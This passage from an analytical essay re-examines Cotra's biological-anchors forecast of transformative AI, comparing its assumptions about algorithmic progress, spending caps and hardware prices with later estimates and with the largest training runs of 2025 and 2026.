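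The breakthroughs that Cotra treated separately affect only the 10% probability that the requirement exceeds every anchor. In one copy of the spreadsheet, it falls from 10% in 2025 to 3% in 2100, so breakthroughs can add at most seven percentage points to the forecast. An advance that cut the compute needed for an already feasible training run by a factor of 1,000 would have to count as ordinary progress, and the ceiling would limit its effect.

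### Why the ceiling matters as much as the rate

The earlier example, with a 2020 requirement of 10³⁴ FLOP, shows how much the ceiling can limit the effect of a faster halving rate. With a halving time of 2.5 years and a ceiling of three orders of magnitude, arrival came in mid-2042 at a cost of $407 billion. Suppose algorithms halve the requirement every 8 months instead.

With the same ceiling, the requirement falls to its minimum of 10³¹ FLOP in 2026 and stays there. The budget buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, which is too little by a factor of 25,000, or 14.6 doublings. Only spending and hardware can close the rest of the gap, at 0.9 doublings a year:

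14.6 ÷ (1/2 + 1/2.5) = 16.2 years

Arrival comes just over a year sooner, in early 2041, and the cost falls to about $280 billion. Any halving time shorter than about 2.1 years gives the same date, because algorithms will have reached the ceiling by then.

Without a ceiling, the requirement has already fallen to 5.5 × 10³¹ FLOP by 2025. The budget is too small by a factor of 138,000, or 17.1 doublings, and algorithms keep contributing 1.5 doublings a year:

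17.1 ÷ (1/2 + 1/2.5 + 1.5) = 7.1 years

Arrival then comes in early 2032 at a cost of about $12 billion. For this to happen, algorithms must cut the requirement about 300,000-fold in twelve years.

The next table repeats the calculation for other ceilings.

| Most that algorithms can cut the requirement | Halving every 2.5 years | Halving every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 2047, $475 billion | 2047, $475 billion |
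| 1,000-fold | 2042, $407 billion | 2041, $280 billion |
| 10,000-fold | 2042, $407 billion | 2037, $77 billion |
| 100,000-fold | 2042, $407 billion | 2033, $22 billion |
| No limit | 2042, $407 billion | 2032, $12 billion |

If the compute requirement halves every 2.5 years, raising the ceiling on algorithmic progress above 1,000-fold doesn't change the forecast date, because algorithms will not have improved that much by 2042. Faster halving doesn't change the date either if the ceiling is 100-fold. The date becomes much earlier only if progress is faster and the ceiling is higher.

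The same is true of the whole forecast. The next table shows the probability that a transformative model is affordable by each year, based on the rough reconstruction from the previous section.

| Year | Cotra's halving times and ceilings | Halving every 16 months, same ceilings | Halving every 16 months, no ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 7% | 11% | 12% |
| 2036 | 20% | 26% | 35% |
| 2050 | 55% | 55% | 77% |

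Cotra's slower halving times therefore mainly lowered the probabilities for the early years. By 2050, algorithmic progress has reached its ceiling for every anchor except evolution, so the probability is the same with either set of halving times. Using the faster halving times and also removing the ceilings raises the 2050 probability by 22 percentage points.

The halving time probably matters somewhat more in Cotra's actual spreadsheet, where progress slows gradually as it approaches the ceiling. But entering a faster rate there without changing the ceilings should still move the median date much less than the new rate alone would suggest.

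## How fast has the compute requirement fallen in practice?

Researchers who have measured algorithmic progress since Cotra's report have all found a faster rate than she assumed. Her halving times of 2 to 3.5 years mean that the compute requirement falls by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 each year. Later central estimates of this factor range from about 1.6 to 60. Part of this spread is due to poor data, but researchers have also measured different things under the same name. Only some of these measurements are relevant to a system that nobody has trained.

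### Estimates from existing models

Most estimates start with a list of models, with each model's release date, test scores and training compute. Researchers estimate how much of the improvement in scores came from extra compute, and count the rest as algorithmic progress.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu obtained their nine-month halving time for image classifiers this way in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. They concluded that better algorithms and extra compute had contributed about equally to progress. Even the slow end of their 95% interval is close to the fastest rate in Cotra's report.

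*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied systems much closer to the ones Cotra had in mind. It used over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on Wikitext and Penn Treebank, two standard collections of text for testing how well a model predicts language. The compute needed to reach a given score halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months.

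Their formula assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. Anson Ho, their lead author, later reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, where he admits that this assumption is false. He reports Parker Whitfill's argument that the true rate could be up to nine times slower, and calls it a potentially devastating rebuttal.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, allowed for such differences by estimating a separate effect for each major developer. They used 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on a broad test called MMLU-Pro. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft used it 60 times as efficiently. Progress shared by the whole field still cut the compute needed for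 a given score 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of the period. The midpoints of those parts are just over a year and a half apart, so this is about 3.5-fold a year. Allowing for differences between developers did not produce a slower rate than the 2024 estimate, although the two estimates cover different years.

Another problem is that a single test covers only a few years, because models soon get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

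C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that shared the same data and algorithms. Only three families had enough results, all of them Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

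e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

This result depends heavily on the twelve Llama models. The Llama 2 family gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20. If compute helps less, better algorithms must explain more of the improvement. The full range is 1 to 50. The same method gives a factor of 9 (range 3 to 40) for the models that had the best algorithms of their time, rather than the highest capability.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, used a simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of a dozen score levels on an index that averages ten tests, it listed the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and measured how fast the record fell between 2023 and 2025. The compute required fell by a factor of 16 a year at the median level and 57 in a weighted average,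 but the factors for individual levels ranged from 2 to 30,000.

As a check, MIRI compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute requirement would fall 40-fold a year.

### Estimates from experiments

Two groups trained old and new designs themselves, which let them change one thing at a time.

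Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the inventions behind the efficiency gains from 2012 to 2023. They removed improvements from a small modern network and measured how much more compute it then needed. They also trained old and new designs at several sizes and extrapolated the difference to the large models of 2023. These experiments, together with published estimates for one invention they did not test, account for a 3,360-fold gain, or 2.1-fold a year. They compare this with the 22,000-fold gain reported in the 2024 study of language models.

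In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of training text from the same years. They trained the resulting models with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. The compute needed to reach the same score fell by a factor of 1.57 a year.

The next table converts all these estimates to the same units. The Mertens figure is the 7.5-fold gain expressed as a yearly rate.

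| Estimate | What it covers | Factor per year | Halving time | Range of the factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | A transformative model | 1.32 | 2.5 years | 1.22–1.41 across the anchors |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.68 | 16 months | |
| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | Image classifiers | 2.5 | 9 months | 1.4–8 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 8 months | 1.8–5.3 |
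| Gundlach and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023, from experiments | 2.1 | 11 months | |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, 2022–2025 | 3.5 | 7 months | |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Most capable models | 6 | 4.6 months | 1–50 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Models with the best algorithms | 9 | 3.8 months | 3–40 |
| MIRI | Reaching an existing level again, 2023–2025 | 16–60 | 2–3 months | 2–200 |
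| Patel and Han | Small models from public designs and data, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 18 months | 1.49–1.65 |

Patel and Han's narrow range covers only one standard deviation, and they expect the real uncertainty to be larger. MIRI's range is an 80% interval around its overall expectation of 20-fold a year. Ho's own best guess, in his review for Epoch AI, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He adds that his guess might change from day to day. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, needed such a rate for an economic model of AI research and found that existing estimates differed by an order of magnitude.

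### Reaching an old level or a new one

MIRI measured what it calls catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. Progress at the frontier is the increase, due to better algorithms, in the highest capability that developers can reach with a given amount of compute. It is harder to measure because nobody spends large sums training a huge model with outdated methods just to see how it performs.

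Catching up is easier partly because developers can learn from the model they are trying to match. In distillation, a small model trains on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. Estimates of this kind leave out the compute used to train the larger model. According to Ho's review, distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of performance but doesn't let developers reach a higher level with the same compute.

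The rate also looks faster if the first model to reach a level used compute inefficiently. In MIRI's data, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach one of the levels. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with roughly a tenth of the compute, a drop too large to attribute to a week of algorithmic progress.

Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the Rosetta Stone paper, argued that the result depended entirely on Grok 3 and a large Llama model. MIRI repeated the analysis without them. The median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44, so Shah withdrew the claim. He still considered the method unreliable, but agreed that threefold a year was too low for catch-up progress. For the following year, MIRI guessed a 20-fold reduction and Shah guessed about 13-fold.

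Mertens and colleagues found a similar contrast within a single dataset. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in about two years. But the best model of the last period used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best model of the first, and that increase alone could explain the whole improvement in score. This second result is limited because it compares only two models, and the later one, GPT-4.5, was inefficient by OpenAI's standards. Also, algorithms can improve quickly and still contribute a small share of progress when compute grows 5,000-fold.

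### Gains that grow with the size of the training run

The largest single gain in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of language network, with Transformers. The gain grew with the amount of compute used. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the larger training runs of 2023, at about 10²² FLOP, they estimated that even an early Transformer had a 352-fold advantage over an LSTM.

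A second change also mattered more at larger scale. In 2022, researchers discovered that developers had been making models too big and training them on too little data. Correcting this multiplied the gain by 3.7. Everything else in the reconstruction multiplied it by 2.6, so the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

Part of the measured progress may therefore come from bigger training runs. After developers switched to Transformers, the advantage over LSTMs kept growing because compute grew, even without further inventions. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, attributes most of the 8-month halving time to this effect.

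The measured rate also depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, Transformers that use only part of the network for each word. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs rises by about 63% a year as training runs grow, but they are always about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so that comparison shows no yearly progress.

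Cotra's forecast starts in 2020, when leading language models were already Transformers, so it should not count the gain from the switch to Transformers. Without that gain, the reconstruction leaves about a tenfold improvement by 2023 (3.7 × 2.6), some of which came before 2020. A halving time of 2.5 years would give only a 2.3-fold improvement from 2020 to 2023. There is still some evidence of faster progress on this comparison, but it is much weaker than when the switch is included.

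The extrapolation is uncertain. Ho's review notes that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude short of the models they are meant to explain. The reconstruction also leaves out the effect of better training data.

If gains do depend on scale, algorithmic progress should slow when budgets stop growing quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while training compute grows enough to make use of them, so capability eventually stops improving once compute stops growing. Discovering better algorithms may also require large budgets. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a review by University of Chicago researchers, who found that the largest past advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Cotra's calculation does not link algorithmic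 progress to budgets in either way.

### Better data and longer reasoning

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. In experiments by Patel and Han, newer data reduced the compute requirement 12-fold over six years, while newer model designs reduced it only 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it about 15-fold, which is less than the product of the two gains. Better model design alone reduced the requirement 1.24-fold a year, halving it every 3.2 years, which is within the range Cotra used.

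*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the right settings for it, improvements in learning algorithms have produced less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. Cotra's rate is therefore about right for algorithms in the narrow sense, but too slow if one counts everything that reduces the compute a developer needs.

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues more broadly that data explain most of the gains. According to Ho's review, Millidge cites the shift from raw web pages to carefully filtered and often AI-generated text, and the large sums that developers pay for data. Ho adds that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, have fairly similar designs. If efficiency rose 10-fold a year, as Ho guesses, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2,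 a gain that changes in design can hardly explain.

In Cotra's calculation, a saving in compute counts whether it comes from better data or a better algorithm. But data gains may not continue at the same rate. Most of the datasets Patel and Han tested were selected from the same web crawl, and developers can improve a fixed stock of text only so far. Patel and Han also suspect that careful selection helps small models more than large ones, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text too.

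Reasoning models raise a different problem because they work through a question at length before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to use. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Ho and Berg that the benefit of the first reasoning models was equivalent to using about 10 times as much compute in pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. But these models cost much more to run, and a forecast that counts only training compute leaves this cost out. Developers also publish little about how much compute they use in the later stages of training, so none of the estimates fully captures progress there.

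Some gains may also be counted twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a company that buys more chips, finds that the chips spend more time waiting for data, and rewrites its software to bring that wait back down. If the company calls this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also counts the full power of the new chips, it counts the same improvement twice. Cotra has a separate trend for FLOP per dollar, so gains of this kind belong there.

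The essay illustrates the difference with nanochat, which matches GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training nanochat cost $73 seven years later, a 600-fold reduction. The essay attributes roughly a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 8 to better data, 5 to better learning algorithms and 2.5 to software tuned to the hardware. Without the cheaper hardware, the cost would have fallen about 1.9-fold a year.

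### Which rate belongs in a biological-anchors forecast?

The forecast depends on how fast the compute required for the first transformative model falls, relative to what 2020 methods would require. MIRI's catch-up rate is the wrong one to use, because the first developer has no stronger model to learn from. The frontier rates are more relevant, but they measure progress on existing tests. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a later forecasting tool, takes the rate for image classifiers, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, and multiplies it by a separate setting called the "domain transfer multiplier", because progress on transformative models might be faster or slower.

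There are good reasons to set that multiplier below one. Developers can tune models to do well on popular tests, and Cotra made a similar point when she chose a slower rate. Ho thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models generalise to some extent. Data are probably a bigger concern, because much of the improvement came from text and exercises chosen for the skills that developers were testing, and good examples of work that takes months are much harder to collect. The measured rates also come from years when training runs grew several-fold a year, while Cotra expected spending to reach its cap around the 2040s.

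Cotra's worry about narrow problems, however, applies less to language models than to the image classifiers she had to work from, because a language model's abilities tend to improve together. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that their single capability score explained 81% of the variation in results on tests with more than 40 scores. It also explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the length of software and research tasks that models could complete.

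Some of the effects that make past rates hard to interpret could also support the forecast. Most of Cotra's anchors imply training runs far larger than any in these studies, and an algorithm whose advantage grows with scale would help most in those runs. The estimates also miss much of the progress in reasoning and other later stages of training. The first developer can also use existing models to write code or generate training data, even if they are less capable than the one it is building.

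Two- to sixfold a year is a reasonable range for recent progress at the frontier, which corresponds to a halving time of about 5 to 12 months. How much of this progress carries over to a transformative model is a matter of judgment, but Cotra's slower rate, a halving every 2.5 years, requires a very large discount. At threefold a year, the requirement halves about 1.6 times a year, compared with 0.4 times at Cotra's rate. Someone who accepts the threefold rate for language models and keeps Cotra's figure must think that only a quarter of the progress carries over. At sixfold, the share would be less than a sixth. Such a discount is hard to defend when the gains extend across so many different tests, unless work that takes months depends on skills that none of those tests measure.

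Anyone who adopts a faster rate also needs to reconsider Cotra's ceilings. If the requirement fell threefold a year from 2020 to 2026, it would fall 729-fold in total, well past the 100-fold ceiling for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors. At sixfold a year, it would fall about 47,000-fold, exceeding the ceiling for every anchor except evolution. A modeller who uses the sixfold rate but keeps the ceilings therefore assumes that algorithmic progress under the other five anchors has already ended.

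## How high did the report let spending go, and what has been spent?

In Cotra's forecast, spending on the largest training run rises from $1 billion in 2025 to the cap of 1% of GDP in the early 2040s. The largest known runs of 2025 used almost exactly as much computation as her figures imply. They probably cost well under $1 billion, because a dollar bought more computation than she had guessed.

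### A billion dollars by 2025

*Fermi estimate of future training runs* says that the largest published runs as of 2020, including GPT-3 and AlphaStar, had each cost a few million dollars at most. Going from AlphaStar's $1 million to $1 billion takes ten doublings, or one every six months for five years.

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's inputs with those of forecasters in a 2022 tournament and quotes Cotra's reasons for hers. Cotra thought that six-month doublings matched the recent pace and that companies such as Google could afford them. An OpenAI analysis from 2018 had found a doubling every 3.6 months, though later work with more data gave about six months. She also suspected that companies had already trained unpublished models, for products such as Google Translate, with two to eight times AlphaStar's computation. She thought it quite likely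 that someone would complete a $20 million training run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021.

Cotra's argument was strongest for sums below $1 billion. She expected enthusiasm for deep learning to let several companies spend a few hundred million dollars on a run with little more to show than promising research results. Her conservative forecast used $300 million for 2025. A billion dollars is a lot for a single experiment in any field. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* gives $10 million to $500 million for launching a satellite, $1 billion to $3 billion for a Mars lander and $1 billion a year for running the Large Hadron Collider. In 2022, after technology companies had lost much of their market value, Cotra thought a billion-dollar run by 2025 was a little less likely than she had before.

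### From $1 billion to $100 billion

Cotra based her estimate for later years on what a company could raise if it thought a transformative model was within reach. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each held more than $50 billion. Large technology companies were worth about ten times their cash, close to $1 trillion. She guessed that one of them could borrow 10% to 50% of its value for the project, adding $100 billion to $500 billion. The companies would also grow if AI kept improving. She concluded that one of them could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project by about 2040.

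Cotra guessed that the whole project, including salaries, data, training environments and smaller experiments, would cost two to ten times as much as the final training run. This left about $100 billion for that run in 2040.

A hundredfold increase over 15 years is a doubling every 2.3 years, which Cotra described as about two years. With a doubling time of exactly two years, the equation gives $181 billion in 2040 instead of $100 billion. Hadshar's comparison lists the doubling time as 2.5 years but quotes a passage in which Cotra also describes it as about two.

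### Why 1% of GDP?

The precedents for Cotra's 1% cap were the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about 1.7% of one year's US GDP, spread over five years. Apollo, which put people on the Moon, cost about 3.6% over its four peak years.

The historical figures cover whole projects, while the cap covers only the final training run, so they are only loosely comparable. If a project costs two to ten times as much as its final run, a run at the cap implies a project costing 2% to 10% of a year's GDP. The low end is slightly more than the Manhattan Project, and the high end is nearly three times Apollo. The cap is therefore fairly generous relative to these precedents.

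In the online discussion of the draft, one reader questioned the use of national GDP because multinational companies would probably do the spending, and their fortunes depend more on the world economy than on any one country's. The reader estimated that a cap tied to world output would add at most two or three doublings, or four to six years of growth if spending doubles every two years. Cotra replied that she had considered world output but would then have wanted a lower percentage, because she expected people to coordinate less well across the world than at the scale of a nation. She chose national GDP because it offered more past projects for comparison.

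The choice affects only late arrival dates, so it barely changes the worked example. Under the long-horizon and evolution anchors, developers would wait at the spending cap for decades, and raising the cap fourfold would shorten that wait by several years.

The reader also compared companies with governments. A company has no army or pensions to fund, so it could put a larger share of its resources into AI, but it has far fewer resources. The reader guessed that these two differences would roughly cancel, leaving 1% as a reasonable figure.

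Cotra agreed there was room for a more detailed projection based on a company's expected profit. It would calculate what a rational company should invest from the wealth a transformative model creates, the share its developer keeps and the size of the leading AI company. The reader doubted that expected profit would set the limit, since a company or its owners might fund AI out of altruism or a wish to explore. Cotra thought irrational spending was more likely to be too low than too high, because transformative AI could bring unprecedented profits and companies might be unable to raise enough capital.

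Basing the cap on profit would probably make it much higher. A developer that captured even 1% of world output would take in roughly $1 trillion a year and could pay for a run at today's cap, about $300 billion, within four months. The main argument for a cap near 1% is therefore that it is hard to raise so much money and build enough hardware before anyone knows that the run will work.

### The price of computation

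Cotra estimated that FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years. Progress had been slower between 2008 and 2018 than before, probably because silicon chips were getting harder to improve. But she was reluctant to extend the slowdown over many decades, because the older, faster trend had lasted much longer and had continued through more than one change of technology. Nvidia's A100 chip, released in 2020, also fitted a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years better than one of 3.5 years.

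She expected a one-time sixfold gain within five to ten years from chips specialised for deep learning. Moving data accounted for 70% to 80% of the cost of a graphics chip, and designs that keep data closer to the arithmetic units could cut the total cost to about a third. Storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 could halve the remaining cost.

The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar is 2.5 million times the 2025 value, or about 21 doublings. Cotra thought optical computing might continue progress after ordinary silicon levels off, and she saw three-dimensional circuits, reversible computing and quantum computing as more distant possibilities. She found the forecast plausible until about 2040 and much less clear after that. She thought these estimates were more likely than any others in the report to be "knowably mistaken", because she had not read the semiconductor industry's forecasts or interviewed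 hardware experts.

By 2022 she had found three mistakes in her starting price. Her reference chip, the V100, dated from 2018, and the newer A100 gave two to three times as much computation per dollar. She had used a rental price of about $1 an hour, while large companies paid a third to half of that. She had also assumed that training would use a third of a chip's theoretical speed, and developers had since reached about half. Together these corrections multiply FLOP per dollar by roughly 6 to 13. Her revised figure for 2025 was 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, more than nine times the original.

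### How close was the forecast for 2025?

The original figures imply a largest run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. According to *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), Grok 3, which xAI released that February, used about the same amount. In September, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) cited Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, the largest model known at the time. These are outside estimates, since developers rarely publish their training compute, but both are close to the original figure, which was a guess made five years earlier.

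The price of these runs is less certain. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to chart the cost of the most expensive known run to date. By July 2026 the record was hundreds of millions of dollars in 2023 prices, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4.

The cost of hardware gives a similar answer. Berg and Ho estimate that Nvidia's H100 chip performs 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second for each dollar of its purchase price. Suppose the chip lasts four years, training uses 40% of its theoretical speed, and hardware makes up 80% of the total cost. A dollar then buys

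2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 1.26 × 10⁸ seconds × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

or twice that with 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes at double speed. At those prices, Grok 4's computation would cost between about $280 million and $560 million.

| Forecast or estimate for 2025 | Price of the largest run | FLOP per dollar | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 report | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
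| With her 2022 hardware price | $1 billion | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 3.8 × 10²⁷ |
| Grok 4 | about $280–560 million | about 0.9–1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10²⁶ |

The 2020 report therefore overestimated spending and underestimated how much computation a dollar would buy, each by a factor of about two to four. These errors offset each other, so the report's success in forecasting total computation was partly luck. Correcting only the hardware price, as Cotra did in 2022, would have made the forecast of the largest training run less accurate.

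Her assumed rate of hardware improvement has proved much more accurate than her assumed starting price. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that computing speed per dollar rises by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 a year, doubling every 2.1 to 2.6 years.

### More money, longer runs or cheaper hardware?

Grok 4 used about 5,000 times as much computation as AlphaStar did in 2019. On the estimates above, spending rose by a factor of 280 to 560 and FLOP per dollar by a factor of 9 to 18. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending therefore explains about two-thirds to three-quarters of the growth in computation, and cheaper hardware explains the rest. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* similarly found that spending on training grew much faster than hardware improved over the previous decade.

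Longer runs account for part of the extra spending, because running the same chips for twice as long means paying for twice as many chip-hours. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training times. If that also holds for the step from AlphaStar to Grok 4, then bigger clusters, longer runs and cheaper hardware each contributed roughly a third. Bigger clusters play a larger role in Epoch AI's 2025 projections, where the purchase cost of the cluster behind the largest run grows about threefold a year, while run length initially grows only 13% a year. In both accounts, cheaper hardware matters less than extra spending.

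By two estimates, the cost of frontier runs has grown more slowly than the fourfold a year that Cotra assumed up to 2025. An analysis reproduced on the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, found that their hardware and energy cost had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. At that rate, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, two years later than Cotra assumed. Poleg's estimate of a tenfold increase since GPT-4 works out at about twofold a year. Both rates are faster than the 1.4-fold a year that Cotra assumed from 2025.

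In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, although it estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Cotra's equations give 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for 2026, 50% more than Grok 4 used. A developer may have completed a larger run without disclosing it, and Cotra had warned that record runs would be completed well before anyone published them.

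Developers also had reasons to hold back on large training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies using a great deal of compute on experiments to find better training methods before committing to a long run. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some leading models cost far less to train than the record. Epoch AI cites comments from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

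### The run, the compute bill and the data centres

News reports about AI spending usually give sums far larger than the price of a single training run. A developer's yearly compute bill pays for all its training runs and experiments, and for answering customers' requests. Capital spending pays for buildings, chips and power equipment that will last for years, which companies often buy to rent out.

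| Quantity | Recent figure | Share of US GDP | Does Cotra's cap apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known training run | Hundreds of millions of dollars | 0.001–0.003% | Yes |
| OpenAI's compute for 2026 | About $50 billion | 0.16% | No |
| Anthropic's compute, third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $10 billion, or almost $40 billion a year | 0.13% | No |
| Capital spending of four technology companies, planned for 2026 | About $725 billion | 2.4% | No |

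The OpenAI figure is a commitment reported in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The Anthropic figure comes from Epoch AI's *Publications* page, which adds that the company spent only $433 million in 2023 and that its compute spending grows fourfold a year, while OpenAI's grows threefold. Tom's Hardware reported the capital spending figure, which combines the plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta after their first-quarter results. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) had put it at nearly $700 billion and noted that part of the money pays for future capacity, such as data-centre leases and power contracts, and for maintaining existing systems.

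Four companies together are spending more than twice the cap's share of GDP on equipment, while the largest known run costs less than 1/300 of the cap. The capital spending is weak evidence of how close any run is to the limit, but it does show that private companies can raise more than 1% of GDP in a year for computing. Cotra had used government megaprojects as evidence that such sums could be raised.

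A run's cost includes only part of the cluster's purchase price, though the two figures can also be confused. A run that occupies a cluster for 100 days uses up about 7% of a four-year working life, so a $10 billion cluster adds less than $700 million to the run's cost. Cotra based her hardware price on rental rates, so her cap applies to this smaller sum. With US GDP at about $30 trillion, a run at the cap costs about $300 billion. If all of that paid for 100 days' use of hardware, the hardware would have cost more than $4 trillion to buy. A developer could easily hit physical limits on building such a cluster before reaching the cap.

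The price of a training run excludes much of the cost of developing a model. In the analysis on the Longterm Wiki, hardware, including compute for experiments as well as the final run, made up 47% to 67% of the development cost of models such as GPT-4. Research staff made up 29% to 49% and energy 2% to 6%. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that final runs account for a minority of research compute spending, based on the stock-market listings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. If final runs account for less than half of compute spending, and compute for 50% to 70% of the total, a whole programme costs at least three to four times as much as its final run. This estimate combines figures from different companies, but it fits Cotra's range of two to ten.

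Cotra's spending curve shows the most that a developer would pay for a run it expected to be transformative. No developer has claimed that about Grok 4, so what companies have paid is only a lower bound on what they would be willing to spend. OpenAI's commitment for 2026 amounts to about $14 billion every 100 days, ten times the $1.4 billion in Cotra's equation for that year. At 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, $14 billion would buy 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. OpenAI could not use all of it for one run without abandoning its customers and its other research, and its chips are not all in one place. But a company convinced that one run would produce transformative AI could probably pay several times more than Cotra allowed for 2026.

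### What could a national project buy?

Berg and Ho estimated that the United States could carry out a training run of up to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027 if it pooled the country's AI computing and funded the run like the Manhattan Project or Apollo. That is about 500 times the compute used to train Grok 3 and 10,000 times that used to train GPT-4. They were not predicting or recommending such a project.

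They began with peak yearly spending. The Manhattan Project reached 0.4% of GDP, which is about $122 billion today. NASA reached about 0.8% at the peak of Apollo, or $244 billion. They took the higher sum, assumed that the project received it in each of three years, and spent 80% of it on hardware. Each year's hardware is 30% better value than the last, so the three years count as 1 + 1.3 + 1.69, or 3.99 years' worth at the first year's prices. With the H100's speed per dollar, a run of 100 days (8.64 million seconds), 40% utilisation and a doubling for 8-bit numbers, the total is

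0.8 × 3.99 × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

Berg and Ho checked this against Nvidia's sales. They extended the trend in its revenue, took the US share, and got about $230 billion of new hardware a year, close to the Apollo figure. By the end of 2027 the US would have computing power equal to 27 million H100 chips. They estimated that a 100-day run on all of them would perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. With the utilisation and precision from their first calculation, the total would be slightly less than 2 × 10²⁹, closer to their headline figure.

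Berg and Ho concluded that chips would run short before power did, although power had looked like the most serious obstacle. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, allowing for improvements in energy efficiency. New York City uses 5.7 gigawatts on average, and the world's largest nuclear plant produces about 7.1. Power plants above 3 gigawatts have typically taken around five years to build, but companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could direct that power to the project under the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first. It could also expand data-centre sites under way in Texas and Pennsylvania and take electricity from nearby plants.

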